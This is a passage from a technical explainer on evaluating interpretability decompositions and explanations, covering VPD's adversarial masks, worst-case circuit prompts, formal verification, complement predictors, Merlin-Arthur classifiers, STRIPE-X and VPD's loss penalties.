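Each step of the search requires running the model forwards and backwards, so a thorough search on every batch would make training very slow. VPD instead keeps one set of r values throughout training and improves it a little on each batch. A batch contains 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. Each position has its own r for every subcomponent, so there are about 1.3 billion values in total.

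On each batch, the adversary updates r twice. The program then computes the loss under the resulting masks and uses it both to improve the decomposition and to update r a third time. The next batch contains new texts but starts from the previous batch's final r values. The adversary therefore makes 1.2 million updates over the 400,000 training steps.

The step size is 0.01, so the three updates per batch typically move an r by about 0.03, and an r needs roughly 30 batches to get from 0 to 1. By then it has been updated on 30 different texts, so the adversary has little chance to fit its mask to any one of them, and the r values that build up are mostly those that increase the error on many texts.

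The drawback is that a persistent adversary can get stuck. If it stayed at the local maximum in the example, with r₂ = 1, it would always keep the second subcomponent whole. The importance value of 0.2 would then have no effect on the adversarial loss, so the loss wouldn't reveal that the value was too low. Training might even shape the decomposition to keep the adversary at a harmless mask, so that the loss would be low even though other masks did great damage.

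Bushnaq and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and call the persistent masks efficient but "not principled". To evaluate a decomposition, they start a new search on every batch and run it for more updates than in training. A new search can also get stuck, but training could not have influenced where.

### Results at different strengths

The fresh adversary's strength depends mainly on how many updates it makes. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this on a batch of 128 texts. The last column shows e raised to the power of the KL divergence, which is the typical factor by which masking lowers the probability of a token that the target model expects.

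| Adversarial steps | KL divergence | Typical fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 times |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 times |
| 160 | 25.3 | 93 billion times |
| 320 | 40.2 | 3 × 10¹⁷ times |

The decomposition fails against a strong adversary. A masked model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8 from the target model, if the target model is about as accurate as it is confident. After the adversary takes 160 steps, the divergence is three times that, so the masked model is assigning high probability to wrong tokens. All of this damage comes from subcomponents that the selector rated as partly or wholly removable.

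At 20 steps, the masked model still produces text that isn't entirely nonsensical. But the choice of 20 steps is arbitrary, and the divergence is still rising at 320. An adversarial error of 0.83 therefore depends on both the decomposition and the search, so two decompositions can be compared only under the same search. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search relatively primitive, so a better one might produce the same divergence in fewer steps. They also suspect that a decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs.

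The final losses need similar care:

| Masks | KL divergence at the end of training | KL divergence in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial, persistent | 0.57 | not used |
| Adversarial, fresh | not used | 0.93 |

The two adversaries ran with different settings, so the difference between 0.57 and 0.93 doesn't show that the persistent adversary got stuck. The persistent adversary gives each text in the batch its own r values, makes only three updates per batch, and masks a random selection of the 24 matrices. The fresh one uses the same r values for every text in the batch and searches for longer on each batch.

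The two training losses are easier to compare, because both come from masking random selections of the matrices. The persistent masks do more than twice the damage of random ones, on texts they have had almost no time to adapt to. This may be partly because they remove more, since a random mask keeps half of each subcomponent rated 0. Either way, the decomposition still has faults that the same masks expose across texts.

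### When the adversary exploits noise

More robustness isn't always better, because an unrestricted adversary can break decompositions that most researchers would accept. It does this by exploiting the small noise from inactive circuits. If 50 inactive circuits each add 0.01 to the output on one text and another 50 each subtract 0.01, their effects cancel, but the adversary can shift the output by 0.5 by removing the 50 that subtract.

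On another text, the same circuits contribute noise with different signs. Of the 50 that the mask removes, about half now add and half subtract, and their total is typically only about 0.07. A mask fitted closely to one text therefore has little effect on others. But with a real fault, where for example one subcomponent adds 0.5 on every text and another subtracts 0.5, removing the second shifts the output by 0.5 every time.

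This is why Bushnaq and colleagues make the fresh adversary use the same r for a subcomponent on every text in a batch. The table shows the effect on the average squared error for a batch of 64 texts:

| What the adversary exploits | A separate mask for each text | One mask, fitted to one of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 circuits whose signs vary from text to text | about 0.25 | 0.009 |
| A pair that adds and subtracts 0.5 on every text | 0.25 | 0.25 |

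Sharing the mask nearly eliminates the error from noise and leaves the error from the cancelling pair unchanged. An adversary that considered all 64 texts together could cause an error somewhat above 0.009, but still far below 0.25.

The restriction also suits the way people use decompositions. If we remove the subcomponents that a model uses for biology, we apply the same mask to every text the edited model processes. If that mask happened to match the noise on one text, the edited model would make errors on that text and few others.

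However, sharing a mask across texts works less well when there are many more subcomponents than texts. Suppose there are 10,000 inactive circuits instead of 100. For each one, the adversary can add up its noise over the 64 texts and remove it if the total is negative. Each removal does only slight harm on any given text, but together they shift the output by about 5 on every text. Separate masks could shift it by about 50, so sharing cuts the damage tenfold, but 5 is still well above the noise's normal total of about 1. The damage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, so cutting it by another factor of ten would take 6,400 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they would ideally use the same r for the whole data set, but this would take too much computation during training.

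We therefore can't tell from the divergence of 40.2 alone how much of it comes from faults in the decomposition rather than noise that the adversary has fitted. We could find out by searching for a mask on one batch and then applying it to new texts. Only damage that persisted on the new texts would indicate a fault rather than noise.

### An adversary for a single prompt

Researchers often want to explain one prediction on one prompt, so there are no other texts to share the mask with. An adversary with thousands of idle subcomponents to choose from could then fit its mask to the noise on that prompt, and the search for an explanation would have to keep many of those subcomponents just to prevent this.

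For this case, Bushnaq and colleagues devised an adversary that may alter only the subcomponents that the original decomposition identifies as in use on the prompt. Even a simple prompt uses hundreds of them, so the adversary still has many combinations to try. In the example of 100 inactive circuits, it could no longer shift the output at all.

The restriction makes the test depend on the original ratings. If the selector wrongly gave a subcomponent an importance of 0 on this prompt, the restricted adversary never tests it, and the single-prompt explanation contains the same mistake. The restricted search can therefore show which of the subcomponents in use matter for a particular prediction, but it can't check the decomposition it started from.

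Single prompts also provide the most direct comparison of random and adversarial masks. For "The princess lost her crown", a search using only random masks kept 14 subcomponents, compared with 6 and 150 in the two searches already described. With those 14, adversarial masks pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005, as they did with the 6. So using random masks in the search did not prevent the failure here, even though the subcomponents were frozen.

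The adversary in these single-prompt tests was weak, making only four updates with a step size of 1. It still destroyed the prediction from six subcomponents, so that result doesn't depend on an extreme search. The set of 150 scored 0.443 against the same adversary, but a longer search might lower that score a good deal further.

### Robust enough for what?

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer for how much robustness to demand. Their practical standard covers only the removals we might actually make and the inputs we care about.

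This standard helps us choose what to test, but it doesn't define "robust enough". For the biology edit, we can remove the relevant subcomponents, run the model on texts for which the selector rated them all 0, and measure the KL divergence from the target model. Suppose the divergence is 0.05 on average and 3 on one text in a thousand. We still can't tell whether the decomposition is robust enough, because the standard doesn't set an acceptable divergence or failure rate. Someone with a different edit in mind might also reach the opposite conclusion about the same decomposition.

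It also assumes that people find bad combinations only by accident, whereas researchers often use an optimiser to choose what to remove. The search that found six subcomponents for "her" used one, and its result was not robust. Anyone who trains an edit by gradient descent runs a similar risk, even if the decomposition is safe for removals chosen by hand.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the adversary could concentrate on masks built from the subcomponents that matter on other texts in the same batch. This would bring it closer to real uses, because such masks arise when we combine explanations of several texts. A low error would then be direct evidence that the explanations can be combined.

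If we specify the uses in advance, we can also measure how often they go wrong. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a sampling result for circuits that also applies here. Suppose we list the edits we might make and the texts we care about, then draw 1,736 pairs of an edit and a text at random and measure the divergence for each. We can be 99% confident that at most 1% of all possible pairs have a divergence larger than the ninth largest in the sample.

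If we draw 1,736 pairs, about 17 should exceed the true 99th percentile. The ninth largest value falls below that percentile only if eight or fewer draws exceed it, which has a probability of about 1% under the binomial distribution. In general, for n draws, a percentile p and a safety margin ε, we take the value at position (p + ε)n from the bottom, rounded up. The margin here is half a percentage point, and more draws would allow a smaller margin or greater confidence.

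This defines "robust enough" precisely, for example as a divergence below 0.1 in 99% of intended uses. It doesn't limit the divergence in the remaining 1%, where an adversary would look for failures.

### The worst prompts for a circuit

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's own tests concern three published circuits. The adversary in VPD holds the text fixed and looks for the worst mask. They hold the circuit fixed and look for the prompts on which it does worst. One is the GPT-2 circuit discussed earlier, which names the recipient in sentences such as the one about Ann and Bob. Another, also in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. The last is in a small four-layer model and predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function.

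They replaced everything outside each circuit with its activity on another prompt. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, and measured the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit for all one million pairs:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Parameter name | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Name of the recipient | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

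The highest divergences for the names and the parameters are more than five standard deviations above the mean, but the means are also high. At a divergence of 5.15, the circuit typically gives the expected token a probability 170 times too low. One reason is that this test is harsher than the ones researchers used when they found the circuits. In the original data for the name task, the two prompts in a pair differed only in their names, whereas here the place and the object could differ too. The divergence also covers every token in the vocabulary, not just the two names.

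The pattern shared by the worst cases is more informative than their size. For the name task, many involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. An average over all prompts would hide this if such objects were rare. The data contained only eight objects, so others might reveal further gaps.

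For the parameter names, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". With that replacement, the circuit tended to predict "file", although the word did not appear in the prompt it was supposed to complete. This shows that information about parameter names can reach the output from outside the circuit. But the error also depends on the replacement, since the same circuit would have looked better with a prompt that had no such distracting name.

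The year circuit held up best. In all ten of its worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the full model's. As one could have predicted, those cases pair a late year, such as 94, with a replacement prompt whose year ends in 01. Only five two-digit endings are allowed after 94, but 98 are allowed after 01. If the full model spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit spread it over the 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. The observed maximum is 5.31, so this explains which prompts come out worst but not all of the error.

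The sampling result applies here, but the million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so they aren't independent draws. To be cautious, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat them as 1,000 draws, which gives about 93% confidence for a bound on the 99th percentile. The highest value in the table has no such guarantee, because it comes from the worst pair they sampled, and they didn't use an optimiser to search for worse ones.

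They propose using such worst cases to improve circuits as well as to judge them. A researcher could look for the components that respond to romantic objects and add them to the circuit, or an automatic method could include the worst-case error in its objective. They want this because, if developers edit a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, the model being trained may find situations where the edit fails. They describe this as speculation, but it is the same concern as with optimised removals, since training would search for the failures.

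### Proof instead of search

Sampling can miss the worst case, and gradient ascent can get stuck before reaching it. For small networks, a *neural network verifier* can rule out both problems. This is a program that tries to prove that no input in a specified range leads to a forbidden output. It calculates limits on what each layer can produce, so it covers infinitely many inputs without running them one by one.

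Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, but a test of a circuit has to compare two. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, solve this by joining the full model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, and asking the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. They prove two kinds of guarantee:

- *Input robustness*: the circuit stays within δ of the model for every input in a small region around the given examples, with the removed parts fixed at constant values.
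- *Patching robustness*: the circuit stays within δ of the model on the given examples, whatever values the removed parts take, as long as some input in a specified region produces those values.

Their search starts with the full model and considers each part in turn. It removes the part if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee, and otherwise keeps it. For comparison, they ran the same search with an ordinary test on sampled inputs. The parts were neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the other three collections. The table shows the results for input robustness:

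| Images | Parts kept, ordinary test | Robust, ordinary test | Parts kept, proof | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search accepts only circuits proven robust, so 100% of the proven circuits are robust by design. The main finding is that robustness required few extra parts, between one and three on average. Most circuits from the ordinary test failed somewhere in the region, although they had passed on the samples.

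The results for patching robustness were similar. When the search used zeros or averages as replacement values, between 33% and 63% of the circuits stayed within the tolerance for the whole range of replacements. The proven circuits were about the same size, and on the digits they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons against 20.0 and 19.2 for the other two searches. The guarantee covers a whole range of values, which partly solves the earlier problem of choosing a replacement value, though someone still has to choose the range.

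These guarantees cover fewer removals than VPD's permitted masks do. The replacement values must be values the network can produce on inputs in the region, whereas a permitted mask may combine any amount of one unimportant subcomponent with any amount of another. VPD's adversary therefore searches a much larger space than the verifier does, but unlike the verifier, it may miss the worst point in its space. The restriction to producible values also excludes many of the finely tuned combinations that made full robustness seem too strict.

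Hadad and colleagues also show when a guarantee of this kind makes the search for a small circuit more reliable. They call a test *monotonic* if adding parts to a circuit that passes can never make it fail. The usual test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once, is not monotonic. In their example, a network combines six signals with XOR, and the correct output equals the first signal. The second and third signals are identical, so they cancel. A circuit with the first three signals is correct. Removing any one of them makes it wrong, so a search that removes one part at a time gets stuck at three signals, even though removing the second and third together would leave a correct circuit with only one.

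If the test is monotonic, the one-at-a-time search always ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. The every-combination criterion behind VPD is monotonic by definition, because any set that contains the larger circuit also contains the smaller one. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both of their guarantees is also monotonic, provided the replacement region includes the input region and any mixture of reachable activations is itself reachable. The second condition is hard to meet because activations in different parts of a real network usually depend on each other.

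Even then, a smaller circuit made of different parts might exist. To look for one, they collect small groups of parts whose removal breaks the guarantee. Any valid circuit must include at least one part from each group, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does. In some of their runs, the one-at-a-time search had already reached this minimum size, which proves that no smaller circuit meets the guarantee.

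The main obstacle is computation. Certifying patching robustness took an average of 90 minutes for a circuit of about 66 filters in a small vision network on CIFAR-10. VPD's language model has 38,912 subcomponents, each with its own mask at every position in a text. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

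## Which other changes to the training objective help?

Random and adversarial masks change how training tests the importance values. Other methods keep the same masks and add either an opposing network or a penalty for one way of gaming the test.

### A predictor for the words left out

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, added a third network to the usual selector and predictor for text. This *complement predictor* receives only the words that the selector leaves out, and it trains to predict the label from them. The selector trains to help the predictor and to leave the complement predictor with nothing useful. If Lp is the predictor's error and Lc is the complement predictor's error, the selector's loss includes

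max(0, Lp − Lc + h)

where h is the gap the researchers want between the two errors. With h = 0.4, Lp = 0.2 and Lc = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. Further penalties limit the number of words and the number of separate pieces.

Suppose a selector shows the first word of a review when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. The predictor can infer the label from the word's position, but the informative words are all in the remainder, so the complement predictor also does well and the objective penalizes the selector. The same happens in the ten-bit example, where the label is bit 9 XOR bit 10. Even a selector that shows bit 9 for one label and bit 10 for the other gains nothing, because the complement predictor can infer the label from which bit is missing.

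Yu and colleagues prove that a selection minimises the loss if it keeps all the information about the label, leaves a large enough gap between the two predictors' errors, and stays within the size limits. But some encoding explanations also meet these conditions. In the example with three random bits a, b and c, the label equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. A selector can show only a when c is 1, and never show c. The complement predictor then sees b and c, which carry no information about a, so it can only guess the label. ROAR failed to detect this explanation for the same reason.

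The experiments used beer reviews. Some selectors saw only the review, while others first received a label predicted from the whole text. The label improves accuracy but makes a code easier to learn. In the table, the second column gives the share of highlighted words that people also marked, when the selector keeps 10% of a full review. The last two columns are for a harder task, in which the selector sees only the sentences about a beer's appearance and keeps about eight words.

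| Method | Agreement with human marking | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| With complement predictor | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that receives the predicted label | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| With complement predictor | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The third row clearly shows encoding. The selected words give almost the same accuracy as the full text (87.1%), yet the rest of the text predicts the label nearly as well. Removing randomly chosen words left an accuracy of 83.1%, so this selector removed less of the evidence than random selection did. For one negative review, it kept ". looks", "no" and "no", whereas with the complement predictor it kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

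The first two rows show that the complement predictor helped much less where there was little encoding to prevent. It also left a lot of evidence outside the explanation, since 73% is far above chance. People shown only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time with the full method and 63.5% with the original selector and predictor.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) also lets the opponent choose features. The classifier, Arthur, receives features from one of two selectors, with no indication of which. Merlin selects features that lead Arthur to the right label, while Morgana selects features from the same input that lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur can also output "Don't know".

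If sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and pictures of islands, Merlin could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. But Morgana could then show the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". Arthur does better to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show something that Morgana can't find in the other class.

This exposes codes that the earlier tests missed. When ten bits each match the label 60% of the time, a selector that shows a matching bit gets nearly perfect accuracy from EVAL-X. Morgana can show a bit that doesn't match, which fools Arthur on every input except the 0.6% where all ten bits match. In the example with a, b and c, Morgana can show the bit that doesn't matter, which has the wrong value half the time. Merlin can prevent this by showing c as well, because Morgana can't change its value.

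Arthur's loss is

(1 − γ) × (error on Merlin's features) + γ × (error on Morgana's features)

where Morgana's part is −ln(probability of the right label + probability of "Don't know"). If Arthur gives these 0.3 and 0.5, that part is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 to make Arthur hard to fool.

### What the guarantee says

The guarantee concerns *precision*. To measure the precision of a feature that Merlin shows, find all the inputs that contain it and count the share with the same label. For the sea, this is 50%. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average precision of Merlin's features:

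precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Here ε_c is the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right label from Merlin's features, and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur. Each rate is taken from the class where it is higher, and both can be measured on test data. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller.

α compares the two selectors. Among inputs that contain one of Merlin's convincing features, it divides Morgana's success rate in the wrong class by Merlin's in the right class. A weak Morgana has a low α, which weakens the guarantee.

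κ, the *asymmetric feature correlation*, describes an awkward property of some data. Suppose one class consists of six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with six fish. The other consists of six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with all six fruits. Merlin can show a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. Each fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50%. Yet the strategy fails on just two of the 14 pictures, because the misleading fruits are all in one picture and the misleading fish in another. In this example κ is 6.

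With errors of 5% for both ε_c and ε_s, equal classes and α = 1, the formula gives:

| κ | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 71% | 0.13 bits |
| 100 | 11% | none |

Halving α has the same effect as doubling κ. The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on how well we know these two numbers, and Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently confirm that a data set has a small κ. They prove that κ can't exceed the number of features in an input, but that number is astronomically large if any set of pixels counts as a feature. They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to discover features with a large κ even where they exist.

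A complement predictor has the same problem with the fruit and fish. If the selector takes the only fruit out of a picture, the predictor has nothing left to predict the label from.

Wäldchen and colleagues also prove a version without κ, which assumes a perfect Morgana. If Arthur fails on a share ε of the inputs, Merlin's features completely determine the label on some set containing at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. In the fruit and fish example, this set is the 12 pictures with a single object. A perfect Morgana has to try every selection, which is possible for small tables of data. For example, there are 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 features.

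### Testing the guarantee

One experiment with census records set a deliberately biased goal of accepting only men while hiding that the decision depended on sex. Merlin could show one feature per person and was penalized for showing "sex". Without Morgana in Arthur's loss, Merlin hid the dependence by showing education for men and working hours for women. When the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin showed "sex" despite the same penalty. A penalty nearly three times as large made Merlin hide it, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

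The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from these records because both are closely tied to sex. When the two features were left in, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex. This isn't encoding, since the features' values actually predict sex, but someone reading the explanation would still have to recognise the connection.

They also compared the formula with measured precision on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, treating κ and α as small constants. The measured precision was always above the formula's limit. The two were close with large masks, which is some evidence for the assumption. With small masks the limit fell far below the measured value, partly because Arthur tended to stop recognizing one of the two digits when it was given only a few pixels, so the comparison is weak evidence there.

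The theory covers two-class problems in which every input has one definite label. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on this framework and aims to scale it up with concept encodings, but the guarantees it restates still cover only two classes.

Both methods train a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. Merlin's features can explain Arthur's decisions because Arthur sees nothing else. If Arthur trains on a target model's outputs, the features are guaranteed only to be informative about those outputs, and the target model may use other features to produce them.

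Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such classifiers for hiring, with an auditor supplying a separate Morgana. The audit would be reliable only if the auditor's Morgana were about as powerful as the employer's Merlin.

### Subtracting what the selection gives away

STRIPE-X, the score by Puli and colleagues, does not require an opponent. It is the EVAL-X score minus a multiple of the extra information that the selection gives about the label once we know the values shown.

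In *Demystifying Encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath distinguish two standards for a score that evaluates explanations. A weak detector of encoding gives its best score to an explanation that doesn't encode, while a strong detector ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They prove that EVAL-X is only a weak detector and that their own score is a strong one.

The three-bit example shows the difference. Suppose the label matches the relevant bit 90% of the time. The table gives the average of ln q, where q is the probability that a perfect EVAL-X gives to the correct label, and then subtracts twice the information in the selection:

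| Explanation | EVAL-X | Information in the selection | EVAL-X minus twice that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| a if c is 1, otherwise b | −0.44 | 0.10 | −0.64 |

Under EVAL-X, the non-encoding explanation that shows all three bits scores highest, as the weak standard requires. But if an explanation may show only one bit, the encoding explanation in the last row scores highest. This is a serious gap because most methods limit the size of explanations. Subtracting the information once would not have changed the order here, and an explanation that leaks less may require subtracting an even larger multiple.

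A drawback of a very large multiple is that it ranks explanations mainly by whether they encode. In the ten-bit example, an explanation that always shows the irrelevant bit 1 outranks one that shows most of the relevant evidence but leaks a little.

Puli and colleagues designed STRIPE-X to evaluate finished explanations. A selector could also train on it, but STRIPE-X relies on another network to estimate the information in the selection. The selector could learn to exploit that network's mistakes, as it can with EVAL-X.

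### The five terms of VPD's loss

VPD combines its two reconstruction losses with three penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues used these coefficients for their language model:

L = 0.5 × L(adversarial) + 0.5 × L(random) + 0.0002 × L(importance) + 0.0001 × L(frequency) + 10,000,000 × L(leftover)

To calculate the importance and frequency penalties, take one subcomponent and add up gᵖ over all N positions in a batch, where g is its causal importance. Call the total s. Then

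L(importance) = (1/N) × Σ s

L(frequency) = (1/N) × Σ s × log₂(1 + s)

with both sums over all subcomponents. The leftover penalty is the average squared entry of the Delta-components, which hold the difference between the original matrices and the sum of their subcomponents.

The penalty on **total importance** stops the selector from rating every subcomponent as fully important. It sums the importances, each raised to a power p that falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start and 0.40 at the end, while an importance of 1 always adds 1. As p falls, the penalty therefore gets closer to counting the subcomponents in use. Bushnaq and colleagues start at 2 because training is easier there.

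In a sparse autoencoder, a penalty with an exponent of 2 would encourage splitting, because replacing one entry with an activation of 1 by two with activations of 0.5 would cut the penalty from 1 to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues explain in their SPD paper why causal importance avoids this problem. If both halves of a subcomponent are necessary, each has an importance of about 1, so the split doubles the penalty.

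**Frequency of use.** A rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. For example, if one reads a, the other reads b, and both write in the same direction, a single subcomponent can read a + b and do both jobs. If the two mechanisms are never needed together, separating them doesn't reduce total importance, because one subcomponent is in use at a time either way.

The frequency penalty breaks this tie. One subcomponent that is fully important at 1,000 positions has a sum of 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Two that are each fully important at 500 positions have a combined sum of about 8,970. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that errors in a frequently used subcomponent do more total damage, so describing it takes more digits. They say they chose the formula largely by trial and aren't confident it is the best one. They added the penalty partly because some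 subcomponents had seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the number they read was positive or negative.

**Leftover weights.** The third penalty keeps the leftover weights small. It is there because the random and adversarial masks, which should already expose any computation hidden in the Delta-components, don't work perfectly.

The final values in training show how differently the terms are scaled:

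| Term | Final value | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.573 | 0.29 |
| Random reconstruction | 0.242 | 0.12 |
| Importance plus half of frequency | 1,102 | 0.22 |
| Leftover weights | 0.0000024 | 24.0 |

Leftover weights make up 97% of the total loss, although their typical size is only about 0.0015. The total therefore reflects almost nothing of the explanation's quality. In the third row, about 205 subcomponents are in use at a typical position and each adds at most 1, so importance can account for at most about 205 of the 1,102. Most of the pressure for sparsity thus comes from the frequency penalty.

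### Penalties that favour the lookup table

None of these three penalties blocks the lookup table, which has a separate part for each input. Two of them reward it. Suppose a model has ten mechanisms and uses two of them on each of 1,000 inputs, so that each mechanism is important 200 times. Compare the correct decomposition with a lookup table:

| Decomposition | Importance | Frequency | Importance plus half of frequency |
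|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mechanisms | 2 | 15.3 | 9.65 |
| 1,000 parts, one for each input | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

A remainder part with an importance of 0 satisfies the leftover penalty, as in the earlier two-input example. A stronger sparsity penalty alone would therefore increase the incentive for this kind of cheating, and it is safe only with random or adversarial masks.

Making the subcomponents rank-one does rule out a different trivial answer, in which a single part contains the whole model.

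### Matching the intermediate activations

Another penalty measures the difference between the masked model's internal activations and the target model's. Researchers have used it with sparse autoencoders trained end to end, to keep the replacement's intermediate computation close to the original's. In the earlier example of compensating transcoders, one layer outputs 8 instead of 10 and the next corrects the error. The output loss is zero because the final output is right, but the penalty on the intermediate error is (10 − 8)² = 4.

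Bushnaq and colleagues don't normally use such a penalty in VPD. The target model's activations include small amounts of noise from mechanisms that aren't in use. Matching the activations perfectly would mean reproducing this noise, so the selector would have to rate many idle subcomponents as important even though they don't affect the output.

The paper reports trying the penalty in one run. With random masks, the mean squared error of the intermediate activations was 0.33 with the penalty and 0.41 without it. The paper takes this as a sign that the other losses already keep the activations fairly close. The two errors are similar, but we can't tell whether either is small without knowing the typical size of the activations. When the importance values were used as the mask in the main decomposition, the error rose to 0.85, so the internal computation is much less accurate when everything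 unimportant is removed.

Penalizing mismatched activations also wouldn't block the lookup table in a single layer. Each of the table's parts gives the correct output for its own input, so every activation before and after the layer matches. The penalty constrains the activations between layers, but not how a method divides up the weights within a layer.

### The cost of tuning

Each added term needs a coefficient, and the results are sensitive to some of these. In their advice on applying VPD to other models, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the importance coefficient as one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are in use at once. Raising the frequency coefficient has a similar effect to raising the importance coefficient, so the importance coefficient may then have to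 be lowered. If the frequency coefficient is too low, the method tends to find fewer subcomponents that each combine several functions.

The leftover coefficient is much easier to set. They suggest raising it tenfold at a time until the unmasked model is almost identical to the target model, and say that overshooting is usually harmless.

A new model usually also requires a new learning rate, adversary step size and number of subcomponents. Training reportedly works best when the number of subcomponents available is within about a factor of two of the number needed. The main run for the published decomposition had 38,912 available and used 9,972, a difference of nearly a factor of four, so its settings may not have been the best.

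Bad settings can also take a long time to detect. The number of subcomponents in use starts high and falls throughout training as the exponent p falls, so an early count doesn't predict the final one. Early in training, Bushnaq and colleagues watch the importance penalty instead, which they find a better guide.

The opposing players add computation to every step. VPD needs one masked run for the random loss and three for the adversarial loss. It also runs a selector about eight times the size of the target model. Merlin-Arthur training needs two selections for every input, each produced by another network or by a separate search.
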